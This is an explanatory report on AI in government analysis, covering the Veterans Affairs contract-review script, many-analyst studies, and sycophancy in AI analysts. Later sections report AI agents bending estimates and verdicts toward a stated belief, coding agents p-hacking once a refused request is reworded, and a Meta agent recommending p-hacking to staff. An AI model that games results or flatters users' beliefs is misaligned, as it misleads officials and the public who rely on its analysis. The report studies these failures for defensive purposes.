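The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he gave department employees a list of contracts with the "munchable" ones at the top, and that nobody ended a contract "without human review". By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. They included the upkeep of a gene sequencer that helped researchers work on cancer treatments, the analysis of blood samples for a research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care.

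Most of the "nearly 600" cancellations that officials reported probably predate the tool. The department announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, according to The Hospitalist, two weeks before Lavingia started. Even when a cancelled contract was on his list, the list may not have caused the decision, because employees might have cancelled it anyway using the same in-house test.

Later counts of terminated contracts don't settle what the tool did. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the department reported more than 445 contracts "terminated and closed" by 16 May 2025, while Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs found at least 650 terminations between 20 January and 30 May. On 13 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate. In their letter, which the committee published, they asked for the purpose of every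 terminated contract that Lavingia had identified and for the instructions he had received. Answers to both requests would come close to establishing what the tool did.

In September 2026, the inspector general reported that of 2,210 contract actions under review, the department had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775 (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). An action can be a single order under a contract, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The total of 2,210 is close to the number of contracts that the tool flagged, but they may not be the same contracts.

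According to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026), the department had first reported a value of $120.9 billion. In March 2025, it had valued all its contracts at only $67 billion. The tool also inflated values, but this doesn't show that it produced the $120.9 billion figure.

### What the builder and the department say

"I'm sure mistakes were made," Lavingia told ProPublica, adding that he would never recommend that someone run his code and follow its output. He blamed a lack of time and proper tools. According to Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025), he also wrote that agency heads appointed by Trump made the real decisions and that DOGE served as their "fall guy".

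The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". In a statement that ProPublica reported in June 2025, he said the decisions were based on careful reviews by the employees responsible for the contracts, contracting officials and senior leaders. He denied that the cancellations would harm veterans' care or benefits.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers changed outcomes. In late February 2025, before the tool existed, the department planned to cancel about 875 contracts but kept about 300 of them after a closer look, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *VA Reverses Course on Cancelling Some Contracts* (2025). The 1,775 contract actions that survived the later process also suggest that being under consideration was far from a final decision.

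But in the same early period, some employees had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, reports that the inspector general found that deadlines were strict but that the department generally complied with the requirements for ending contracts. Those requirements are fairly easy to meet, because the government may terminate a contract for convenience when it judges this to be in its interest. A termination can therefore follow the rules and still rest on a poor judgement about what a hospital needs. A later section covers experiments on how well people catch errors under such conditions.

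In late March 2025, with Musk's approval, Lavingia published a version of the script on the code-sharing site GitHub. Contractors then wrote to him, hoping to protect their contracts or to learn why they had lost them. DOGE dismissed him in May, the day after the magazine Fast Company published an interview with him. The department declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using the tool.

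### What the list would have revealed without the code

Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same $34 million value about 1,100 times. Those entries add up to roughly $37 billion, more than half the value of all the department's contracts. They could then have confirmed the error without any code by comparing the list with USASpending.

A nurse who knew the contract for the ceiling lifts and saw its entry could have spotted the problem with it, and an IT manager could have done the same for the internet service. If the model's justifications came with the list, a reader could also have searched them for the word "assuming" and seen the repeated claim that staff could do the work. But the reader would probably have taken that claim for a finding about each contract, when it was a presumption Lavingia had put in the prompt.

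The 10,000-character limit, the conflicting rules and the one-sided clarifications were visible only in the code and prompts. Parts of the list could mislead anyone who saw only the list. For example, the model flagged very few contracts as diversity programmes, although the prompt told it to cancel them, so an official might conclude that the department had hardly any. The procurement experts instead attributed the low number to the first few pages of a contract being very unlikely to mention such work.

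The three clarifications in the code are numbered 2, 3 and 4, and the file doesn't show what number 1 was or who removed it. ProPublica asked Lavingia, who guessed that he had disagreed with it.

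## How far do AI analysts disagree when given the same data?

The Veterans Affairs script collected one verdict per contract from the model, so its list didn't show how often a second run would have produced a different verdict. Researchers can measure such disagreement with a *many-analyst study*, in which independent analysts answer the same question with the same data. The early studies used human analysts, so they show how much disagreement to expect even without AI.

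### Human analysts with the same data

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of analysts the same records of football players from the top men's divisions in England, France, Germany and Spain, and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency in that direction, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means equal odds, so the median estimate was that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned.

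Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, chose a question closer to government: does immigration reduce public support for social policies such as pensions and health care? They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries. Of the resulting 1,253 estimates, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, about 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. The teams' written conclusions split as well. Fifty-four rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that the data could not test it. (Some teams submitted two conclusions, because they treated the number of immigrants and the yearly change in that number as separate tests.)

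These were single questions, and the organisers may have picked unusually contentious ones. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers a random sample of 100 published studies, with at least five people reanalysing one claim from each. Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. But most of them still confirmed the original study's main claim, according to *Same Data, Different Results* from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. Analysts therefore disagree about the size of an effect more often than about whether it exists. This matters less to a minister who only needs to know whether a training scheme helps than to one who needs to know whether it helps enough to cover its cost.

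### Why competent analysts diverge

Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread in results, and neither did the other teams' ratings of each analysis. Breznau and colleagues promised every team co-authorship whatever it found, and they too saw no significant link between results and the researchers' skill or opinions. They then recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and tried to predict the estimates from them. The decisions accounted for 2.6 per cent of the variation, and about 95 per cent remained unexplained even after adding the researchers' characteristics. Breznau and colleagues concluded that analysts make many choices so small that they don't notice making them.

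Some of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the football question, which allows two different estimands. To find out whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, an analyst should compare the groups and adjust for nothing. To find out whether referees treat similar players differently, the analyst should adjust for things like playing position, since some positions involve more fouling. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables.

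Limits in the data can also force analysts to make a choice. The football dataset listed each player's league at the time the researchers obtained the records, but it counted red cards from his whole career. A careful analyst could adjust for league, which may treat a card received in Spain as an English one, or leave league out, which fails to correct for any difference in strictness between leagues.

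### Bertran and colleagues' 4,946 AI analyses

In the experiments introduced earlier, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu removed part of this ambiguity by fixing the estimand. They used three datasets: the football records, a long-running series of American voter surveys, and a randomised trial of how AI tools affect the time experienced programmers need for a task. In the football data, the estimand was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card by skin tone. Four language models carried out 4,946 runs in total.

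The researchers also gave each AI analyst one of five *personas*, or instructions about what attitude to take. The standard persona was a rigorous statistician. The negative one added a suspicion that the hypothesis was false, and the positive one added a conviction that it was true. A confirmation-seeking persona told the analyst to search exhaustively for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis and present it as the main result. The strongest version also told the analyst to keep quiet about this and reach the goal by any means, though the analyst was still forbidden to invent data.

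A separate language model then audited each run. It had instructions to act as a critical journal reviewer, read the full transcript and score the work on 12 criteria, including whether the analysis addressed the right estimand and whether the conclusion followed from the numbers. It passed 67 per cent of the runs in the preprint. *ForkSCOPE*, which cites the version published in July 2026, gives 86 per cent. In under 1 per cent of runs, the analyst confused the direction of the result, for example by writing "supported" when the estimate pointed the other way, and the auditor didn't reliably detect the error. Bertran and colleagues fixed these cases with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

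The AI analysts disagreed about effect sizes and verdicts, even after the researchers removed the runs that failed the audit. The share of runs ending in "supported" was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the most sceptical one. Removing the failed runs narrowed this gap. The difference between the merely negative and merely positive personas was modest, so telling an analyst what to believe mattered far less than telling it to keep searching.

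Most offices would presumably give something like the standard instructions, so the spread among ordinary runs matters more to them than the extremes. Bertran and colleagues traced that spread to identifiable choices. In the programmers' trial, the runs differed in how they handled recorded times of zero, which background factors they adjusted for, and how they allowed for repeated measurements. In the football data, they differed in which type of regression they used and how they calculated *standard errors*, which measure how uncertain an estimate is.

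*ForkSCOPE* re-examines 204 of the football runs, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method for calculating standard errors had the strongest link with the verdict, nearly three times as strong as that of the next choice. The method matters here because each player has a separate row for every referee he has met. Treating those rows as independent assumes that they hold more information than they probably do, so an analyst who groups them by player will usually report more uncertainty.

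Suppose both analysts estimate an effect of 0.30 (the numbers are invented). With a standard error of 0.12, the estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, past the usual threshold of about 2, so the verdict is "supported". With a standard error of 0.18, it is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the verdict is "not supported". The analysts have the same estimate and disagree about how to count rows, but an official who sees the two verdicts will think they disagree about referees.

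*ForkSCOPE*'s ranking of choices shows only correlation, because nobody assigned the choices at random and some tend to occur together. All the choices it considers predicted about 29 per cent of the variation in verdicts when tested on runs held back from the calculation, compared with about 8 per cent for the size of the effect. The written reports were also incomplete. A reader could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions in the code from the AI analysts' reports and 53 per cent from the human teams', though only 19 human teams had supplied code to compare.

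### Reading a specification curve

Bertran and colleagues present their results as *specification curves*. The upper half of each chart has one dot per analysis, sorted from the lowest estimate to the highest, with a vertical line through each dot showing its margin of uncertainty. The lower half is a grid with a row for each possible choice and a mark under every analysis that made that choice.

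A table can serve the same purpose for a handful of analyses. The one below has six invented estimates of how much a job-training scheme raised yearly earnings. They differ in their treatment of trainees missing from the tax records and in their choice of comparison group.

| Estimated effect | 95% interval | Trainees missing from tax records | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −£240 | −£680 to £200 | Count as earning nothing | Rejected applicants |
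| −£90 | −£520 to £340 | Count as earning nothing | Other local jobseekers |
| £70 | −£350 to £490 | Count as earning nothing | Jobseekers in the next region |
| £460 | £40 to £880 | Left out | Rejected applicants |
| £590 | £170 to £1,010 | Left out | Other local jobseekers |
| £720 | £290 to £1,150 | Left out | Jobseekers in the next region |

A reader should first check which intervals include zero. The top three do, so those analyses found no clear effect, while the bottom three found a significant gain. The next step is to look for a choice that separates the two groups. Every comparison group appears in both halves of the table, but each way of treating missing trainees appears in only one. The ministry therefore needs to find out whether the missing trainees were out of work or had moved abroad.

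The table does not mean that the scheme has a 50 per cent chance of working. A curve made from independent runs counts a choice every time an analyst makes it. If nine analysts in ten leave out the missing trainees, the curve will look overwhelmingly favourable, even if most of those trainees are unemployed.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* gives a real example of bunching. In the study, 150 AI agents analysed ten years of trading in a large American share fund, and one task was to estimate how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. This choice explained 95 per cent of the variance between agents. Both answers can be correct, because the fund's price rose over the decade, so fewer shares could be worth more money. But a financial regulator who asked whether trading was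 falling would have received a yes or a no depending on how the agent measured volume, which the question didn't specify.

When the agents measured market efficiency, they disagreed over an even smaller choice, one that an official would be unlikely to ask about. Some of them used autocorrelation, which measures how far one price movement predicts the next. Agents that ignored its plus or minus sign found a rise of 1.6 per cent a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6 per cent.

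### The same prompt, ten times

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested whether an office could avoid this disagreement by sticking to one model and one neutral prompt. They used records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick from 2013 to 2024, which had the usual inconsistent names and blank cells. They set a task that a manager might give a junior analyst: combine 12 yearly files, identify people who had been reappointed to the same post, calculate each department's reappointment rate, run a regression of that rate on the number of appointments, and draw a chart.

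They tried six models from three companies at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of zero, a model should nearly always pick the most likely word. They gave the task either as one prompt or as five prompts in sequence, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

Some attempts failed. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run when it received the whole task at once. When it received one step at a time, it got the file locations wrong and completed none. Such failures do little harm in an office because they produce no result to put in a briefing.

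The completed runs are more worrying. Their files nearly always had the right columns and plausible values, but the numbers varied, mostly because the scripts prepared the data differently. For example, if a person has two records from the same year, their sort order can decide which one counts as the first appointment and which as the reappointment. Scripts also differed in whether they kept records with no department name. The regression slopes fell into separate clusters, some positive and some negative, and results differed between identical runs even at temperature zero.

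Most of the runs agreed with a human analyst that there was no statistically significant relationship. Only a small number, all from the single-prompt version, could have led to the opposite conclusion. An official who needed only that broad answer could usually have relied on the runs in this case. Quoting a department's reappointment rate would have been riskier, because the models' rates were often lower than the human's.

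This was one task, and the models had to write their code without seeing its output. Agents that can run their code and correct it should do better at finding lost files. They may not do better at sorting, because code with a different tie-breaking rule still runs without errors.

### Simulated survey respondents

Analysts can also use a language model to produce the data. Companies including Ipsos and Qualtrics now market simulated respondents, which are language models that answer survey questions in the character of, say, a 60-year-old woman on a low income. A department could test a policy on them in an afternoon. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, examined how much the answers depend on the settings.

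The first study used answers from 85 real people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people generally get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Cummins then simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal detail in the prompt, and how the questions were grouped. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

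Small changes in the model's temperature setting changed the answer a lot, and an office that bought such a survey would be unlikely to ask about that setting. With full personal details and one question at a time, GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, which is almost exactly right. It gave −0.18 at 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

The human sample had only 85 people, though. When Cummins repeatedly split it in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulated samples were typically off by only slightly more, 0.26. A polling company can reduce its error by interviewing more people, but simulating another thousand people with a bad setting repeats the error.

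The second study repeated a well-known demonstration that simulated voters reproduce the links between real voters' characteristics and opinions. It used 500 people from a 2016 American election survey and 66 combinations of settings, 53 of which gave usable results. The match with the real pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original simulation. The best combination had been among the weaker ones at recovering the correlation in the first study, so an office can't safely copy settings that worked for somebody else. It would need to check the results against real people's answers, which it was using simulation to avoid the expense of collecting. Newer models did no better than older ones, although the newest in the study were small versions of GPT-5.

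A related problem arises when a department uses a model to score real documents, such as consultation responses. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores that models from seven providers gave to the same company earnings calls. If the models had disagreed because some calls were ambiguous, financial analysts and investors should also have disagreed more about those calls, but the study found no sign that they did. This is consistent with much of the disagreement coming from the models. If so, a department's choice of supplier could affect how hostile the public appears to be.

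### What one run can't tell an office

An office normally commissions one analysis and receives one number. Any margin of error reported with it usually covers only chance variation in which people or events ended up in the data, not how the result would have changed if the analyst had sorted the records differently. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the spread between agents was more than three times the typical agent's standard error for four of the six questions.

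The football study gives an idea of the odds. If a sports ministry had hired one of the 29 teams at random, it would have had a 69 per cent chance of hearing that the effect was significant and a 31 per cent chance of hearing that it was not. In neither case would it have learned that the other answer was common. If it had hired two teams, the chance of getting one verdict of each kind would have been

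2 × 20 × 9 / (29 × 28) ≈ 44%

Two teams would therefore have agreed more often than not. If five independent AI runs each have a 69 per cent chance of reporting "supported", the chance of at least one disagreement rises to about 84 per cent. Most departments cannot hire five human teams, but five AI runs can be cheap. The experiment with 150 agents, including two rounds of revision, cost 1,558 dollars.

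Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies. Using different models matters because runs of one model are not fully independent. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 87 per cent of the agents based on Claude Sonnet measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, but all 50 based on Claude Opus used variance ratios, so an office using only Opus could have missed the other measure even after 50 runs.

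A more detailed request may also reduce the spread of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the documented specification of one human team that had analysed the football data, and let them deviate where they saw reason to. Their estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. This was only one specification, and an official would have to know which details to supply.

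Specialists face the same limitation when each analysis is large. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses AI agents to test how far published findings depend on analytic choices, but it ran the agents only once for each paper. Its authors acknowledge that they don't know how much the list of choices or the results would change if different agents repeated the work. A later section explains how an office can run and report many specifications in an audit.

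### Would newer models agree?

Stronger models have already replaced most of those in these experiments, and one could reasonably argue that better analysts will agree more. Some of that agreement would be a clear improvement, because it would come from removing errors, such as misreading a year. Models also agree well when a question has one natural measure. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI both found that the fund's quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, had narrowed by 6.2 per cent a year.

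The results from 2026 don't settle whether AI analysts try more or fewer analytical approaches than people. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports that they capture much of the variation among human researchers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that they often try more specifications than people do but reach mostly similar estimates. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, however, all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58 per cent of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. A reader could not have learned from the 150 reports that the method was missing.

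Agreement among analysts can make a hidden assumption harder to notice, as the volume question shows. Some of the 150 Claude agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares, so anyone who compared a few of their reports would have noticed the contradiction and found the cause. When the researchers gave the same task to 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 counted shares, and the spread of estimates was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. The question was still as ambiguous, and the one agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8 per cent. But a reader who picked ten of the 35 reports at random would have had a 71 per cent chance of missing that agent, and would then probably have concluded that the fall in volume was a reliable finding.

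Agents can also converge by copying. After the Claude agents had worked alone, the researchers showed them the five highest-rated reports. The estimates then became much closer within the measures that agents converged on. On volume, agents switched measures in both directions, so they can't all have been persuaded by the better argument. Of the agents that had used dollars, 87 per cent switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

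The old British discount rate of 3.5 per cent could go unnoticed for the same reason. If every assistant still supplied it, an official could ask ten of them about the flood wall and get a ratio of 1.41 from each.

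## Does the analysis bend towards what the person asking believes?

Cui and Alexander gave their models a neutral prompt, but requests inside a ministry are often less neutral. An official may mention that the minister is keen on the training scheme, or ask for figures that show it works. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with users or give them what they seem to want. People can learn to discount it in conversation, where it often looks like flattery. It is harder to notice in data analysis, because it can affect the choice of specification or the wording of the conclusion without making the output look unusual.

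Two research teams tested this in 2026 with the immigration data that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. One team found that AI analysts' estimates shifted towards a stated belief. The other found no such shift, but one of its two agents reversed most of its conclusions when asked to find support.

### A belief in the prompt

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave each agent a paragraph describing a scientist's beliefs about immigration. In one version, the scientist wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermined public support for redistribution. In the opposite version, the scientist wanted the laws relaxed and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. Both versions ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither told the agent to look for a particular result.

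Each agent was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round it designed and ran ten specifications, after seeing the results of all earlier rounds. After the tenth round it had to choose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. The researchers ran 20 agents for each belief and repeated the experiment with three other disputed questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. This produced 160 final reports, and the comparisons use only those that passed a review for serious errors.

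Each report on immigration gave an estimate of how much support for government welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates from the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support. This was 72 per cent of the 0.028 difference among 42 human teams with a known stance. Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between researchers' opinions and results, but a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau, the source of the human figure, did find one. The two groups of agents differed only in the paragraph they received, whereas the human teams held their own opinions and may have differed in other ways too.

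The gap in statistical strength, measured in standard errors from zero, was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the human teams. An official who looked only at which results were significant would have seen a much sharper conflict between the agents than between the people.

The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. Choosing among results can produce such a gap from noise alone. If an analyst runs 100 independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, the highest estimate will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero and the lowest about 2.5 below, so two analysts who choose from opposite ends can both report a significant effect. The agents had less room to choose than this because their specifications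 overlapped heavily. The gap was less than half as large as on the real data, probably because real patterns gave the agents more results to choose between.

### From the first round to the final choice

The agents logged every specification, so the researchers could see when the gap appeared. There was almost no gap in the first round. It widened over the following rounds, as agents looked at their results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose a main finding. This happened for all four questions.

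Two agents' notes show how an analysis could bend towards a belief without either agent doing anything improper. Both ran a simple regression that pooled all the countries and got essentially the same small negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration belief recorded a "consistently negative" effect. The agent with the pro-immigration belief wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country with itself over time. This objection is fair, because countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, but it applied equally to the first agent's result, and that agent didn't raise it.

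The second agent's adjustment didn't reliably favour that agent's side, either. Among the 4,392 specifications that passed review, those with the adjustment were somewhat less likely to reach a positive conclusion. The measure of immigration mattered much more. Agents could use the *stock* (the share of residents born abroad) or the *flow* (recent migration). With the other choices held fixed, specifications using flows had about five times the odds of a positive conclusion, and those using stocks had about a ninth the odds. Agents with the pro-immigration belief had roughly twice the other group's odds of using flows.

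An office could try to prevent this by fixing the estimand, as Bertran and colleagues did. In a further test, Miao and colleagues told every agent to estimate the effect of the stock on a combined score for welfare support and still found a similar gap. The agents could still choose the countries, years and control variables. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

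### What the reviewers saw

Most of the analyses passed review, though a reviewer might be expected to catch one that was steered towards a conclusion. Codex checked a summary of each of the 160 final analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137, or 86 per cent, and the pass rates were similar for opposing beliefs. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. A majority of the three passed the analysis in 31 cases, or 78 per cent.

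The human reviewers agreed less than that figure suggests. On average, each reviewer passed 69 per cent of the analyses, and agreement between pairs of reviewers was low. The pass rates may also overstate the quality of the agents' unaided work, because another AI agent had already checked each final script and corrected its method of calculating uncertainty where necessary.

The reviewers followed their instructions, which said that a different defensible choice of measure or sample is not a mistake. They received about as much detail as a published paper gives, and they did not see the other 99 specifications. An economist who sees only one of the six invented estimates for the training scheme may find nothing wrong with it, even if it is the highest or the lowest. The fault, if there is one, lies in how somebody chose the estimate. A later section describes the m-value, which Miao and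 colleagues devised to detect this.

Searching this way used to cost a human analyst days of work. Each agent run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Estimates and verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh and colleagues divide an analysis into two layers. The *design layer* consists of the choices that produce estimates, such as which countries to include and what type of regression to run. The *verdict layer* is the step that turns those estimates into a stated conclusion.

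Suppose a ministry judges its training scheme on six outcomes, including earnings, weeks in work and benefit claims. Two show a clear improvement and four are inconclusive. The verdict is "not supported" if the ministry decided beforehand that at least four had to improve, but "supported" if it decided that one was enough. Without a rule, whoever writes the conclusion can choose the verdict they prefer after seeing the results, without changing the estimates. People do this too. Among the 73 human teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

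Alizadeh and colleagues asked two AI agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent first had to write a plan of up to 750 words without running any analysis. It then had to carry out the plan for all six survey questions about welfare and give one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. In 20 runs per agent with this standard prompt, Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis twice and Codex three times.

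In another 20 runs each, the prompt began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimates hardly changed. Verdicts of support rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which chance could easily explain. The agents did seem to change their methods. Claude Code tended to include more countries, and Codex more often adjusted for country and year. However, none of the shifts in individual choices was statistically detectable with 20 runs, so these details may not replicate.

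The researchers also explicitly told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code then judged the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Codex judged the hypothesis supported in five runs, up from three, and its estimates barely changed.

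| Claude Code's runs | Standard prompt | Instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Share of estimates significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Plan contains a rule for the verdict | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Conclusion quotes a rule from the plan | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked rules for reaching a verdict. Under the standard prompt, a typical Claude Code plan with such a rule might require four of the six outcomes to be significantly negative. With the instruction to find support, 12 of the 20 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Only three runs loosened a standard. In one of them, the agent said after seeing its results that 16 of 18 estimates in the hypothesized direction justified a verdict of support, whether or not they were significant.

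Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, though. The counts imply that at least six of the eight runs that had a rule also ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the standard prompt. Some of the rules may have been easier to satisfy, since demanding ones, such as four out of six, became rarer. Agents may also have written a rule in the plan and ignored it in the conclusion, as the last row of the table suggests. An office that asks for a decision rule therefore has to check that the conclusion follows it.

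### Why the two studies disagree

The studies used the same survey and similar beliefs, but they differed in several ways that could explain why only one found a shift in estimates.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each after seeing earlier results | Written plan before any analysis |
| Estimates compared | One chosen from 100 | Average of all that a run produced |
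| Groups compared | Anti-immigration and pro-immigration | Anti-immigration and no stated belief |
| Reminders of the belief | At the start of every round | None; belief stated in the opening |
| Main models | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

Repeatedly looking at the results is the most plausible explanation, because Miao and colleagues found almost no gap in the first round. An agent that has to plan before it sees any results is in a position similar to that first round. But a plan does not prevent all later searching. All of Claude Code's standard runs produced more estimates than their plans implied, 2.6 times as many on average.

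Forcing the agent to choose one result probably matters as well. If an agent runs 50 specifications and picks the one that suits its belief, an average over all 50 will barely reflect that choice. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from what each team measured. The choice of comparison would also have made a difference. If the two beliefs push estimates equally far from a neutral agent's in opposite directions, comparing anti-immigration agents with neutral ones shows only half the gap between anti- and pro-immigration agents.

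The two studies' prompts differed more than the phrase "stated belief" suggests. Miao and colleagues told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible, and instructed it to recall its perspective at the start of every round. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents not to tune results and mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect. Either the rule or the mention of the earlier study could have made those agents less likely to bend their results towards the stated belief.

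The follow-up with Codex shows that the effect was not limited to one company's model. Claude Code's 18 verdicts of support came from a more recent model than the one in the persona experiment, though newer models might still be less susceptible.

These are all possible explanations. In their follow-up experiments on immigration, Miao and colleagues changed the data, the agent and the estimand, but kept the rounds, the reminders and the final choice. The repeated looks do fit Bertran and colleagues' finding that an instruction to keep searching mattered far more than an instruction about what to believe.

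### Asking for a significant result

*P-hacking* means trying many analyses and reporting one because it is statistically significant. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would do this on request, using four published studies that had found no effect. Claude Code and Codex both refused a plain request to produce significant results and called it misconduct. Both complied when the researchers described the same task as estimating an upper bound by exploring alternative approaches. An official could easily use such wording innocently, since it is normal in planning to ask for the largest effect a policy might have.

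In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who ran a single test chosen in advance would find a significant result 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98 per cent. These were among the newest models available, so the problem has not disappeared as models have improved.

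The arithmetic shows how much searching such rates can reflect. With *k* independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^*k*

which reaches 54 per cent at 15 tests and 88 per cent at about 41. The agents' tests were not independent, so this doesn't reveal how many they ran. It does show that an agent can produce a "finding" most of the time without miscalculating anything.

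Agents sometimes tried to correct for the number of tests they had run. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not restore the proper error rate, because the agent had also used the data to decide which tests to count. To measure the searching, they reran agents on random portions of the data. An agent that chooses an analysis because it suits the question should choose it about equally often whether or not the result is favourable. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search but still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification throughout, so not every agent searches in every setting.

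The ratio can also be used to correct a reported *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one reported if there were no effect. The usual threshold is 0.05. If an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and the ratio is 2.42, the corrected value is about 0.07, so the result no longer meets the threshold.

Staff at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, use an AI agent to analyse tests of product changes. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report that the agent recommended p-hacking to staff who wanted positive results, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. A 28-day test contains 22 seven-day periods. Another user asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove a date whose removal would make the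 result significant.

Meta designed the agent so that ordinary code, not the language model, calculated every reported figure. This prevents invented numbers, but a user can still choose among correct ones. Daley and colleagues say only that this happened in "a number of sessions", so the rate is unknown. Meta now audits completed sessions for requests to select figures in this way, and says that decisions to launch a product should rest on measures and a duration fixed before the test began.

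A request can point the agent towards an answer without mentioning significance. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives the example of a journal asking an agent to "verify that these results reproduce" instead of asking what the code produces. In tests on *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a collection of 221 tasks from 54 published papers, the researchers found evidence of sycophancy under such wording. They warn that this can happen even when the person asking acts in good faith. This matters for government because departments often ask for confirmation, for example when an official asks an assistant to check that a consultant's figures are right.

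### When a ministry asks for "the case for" a policy

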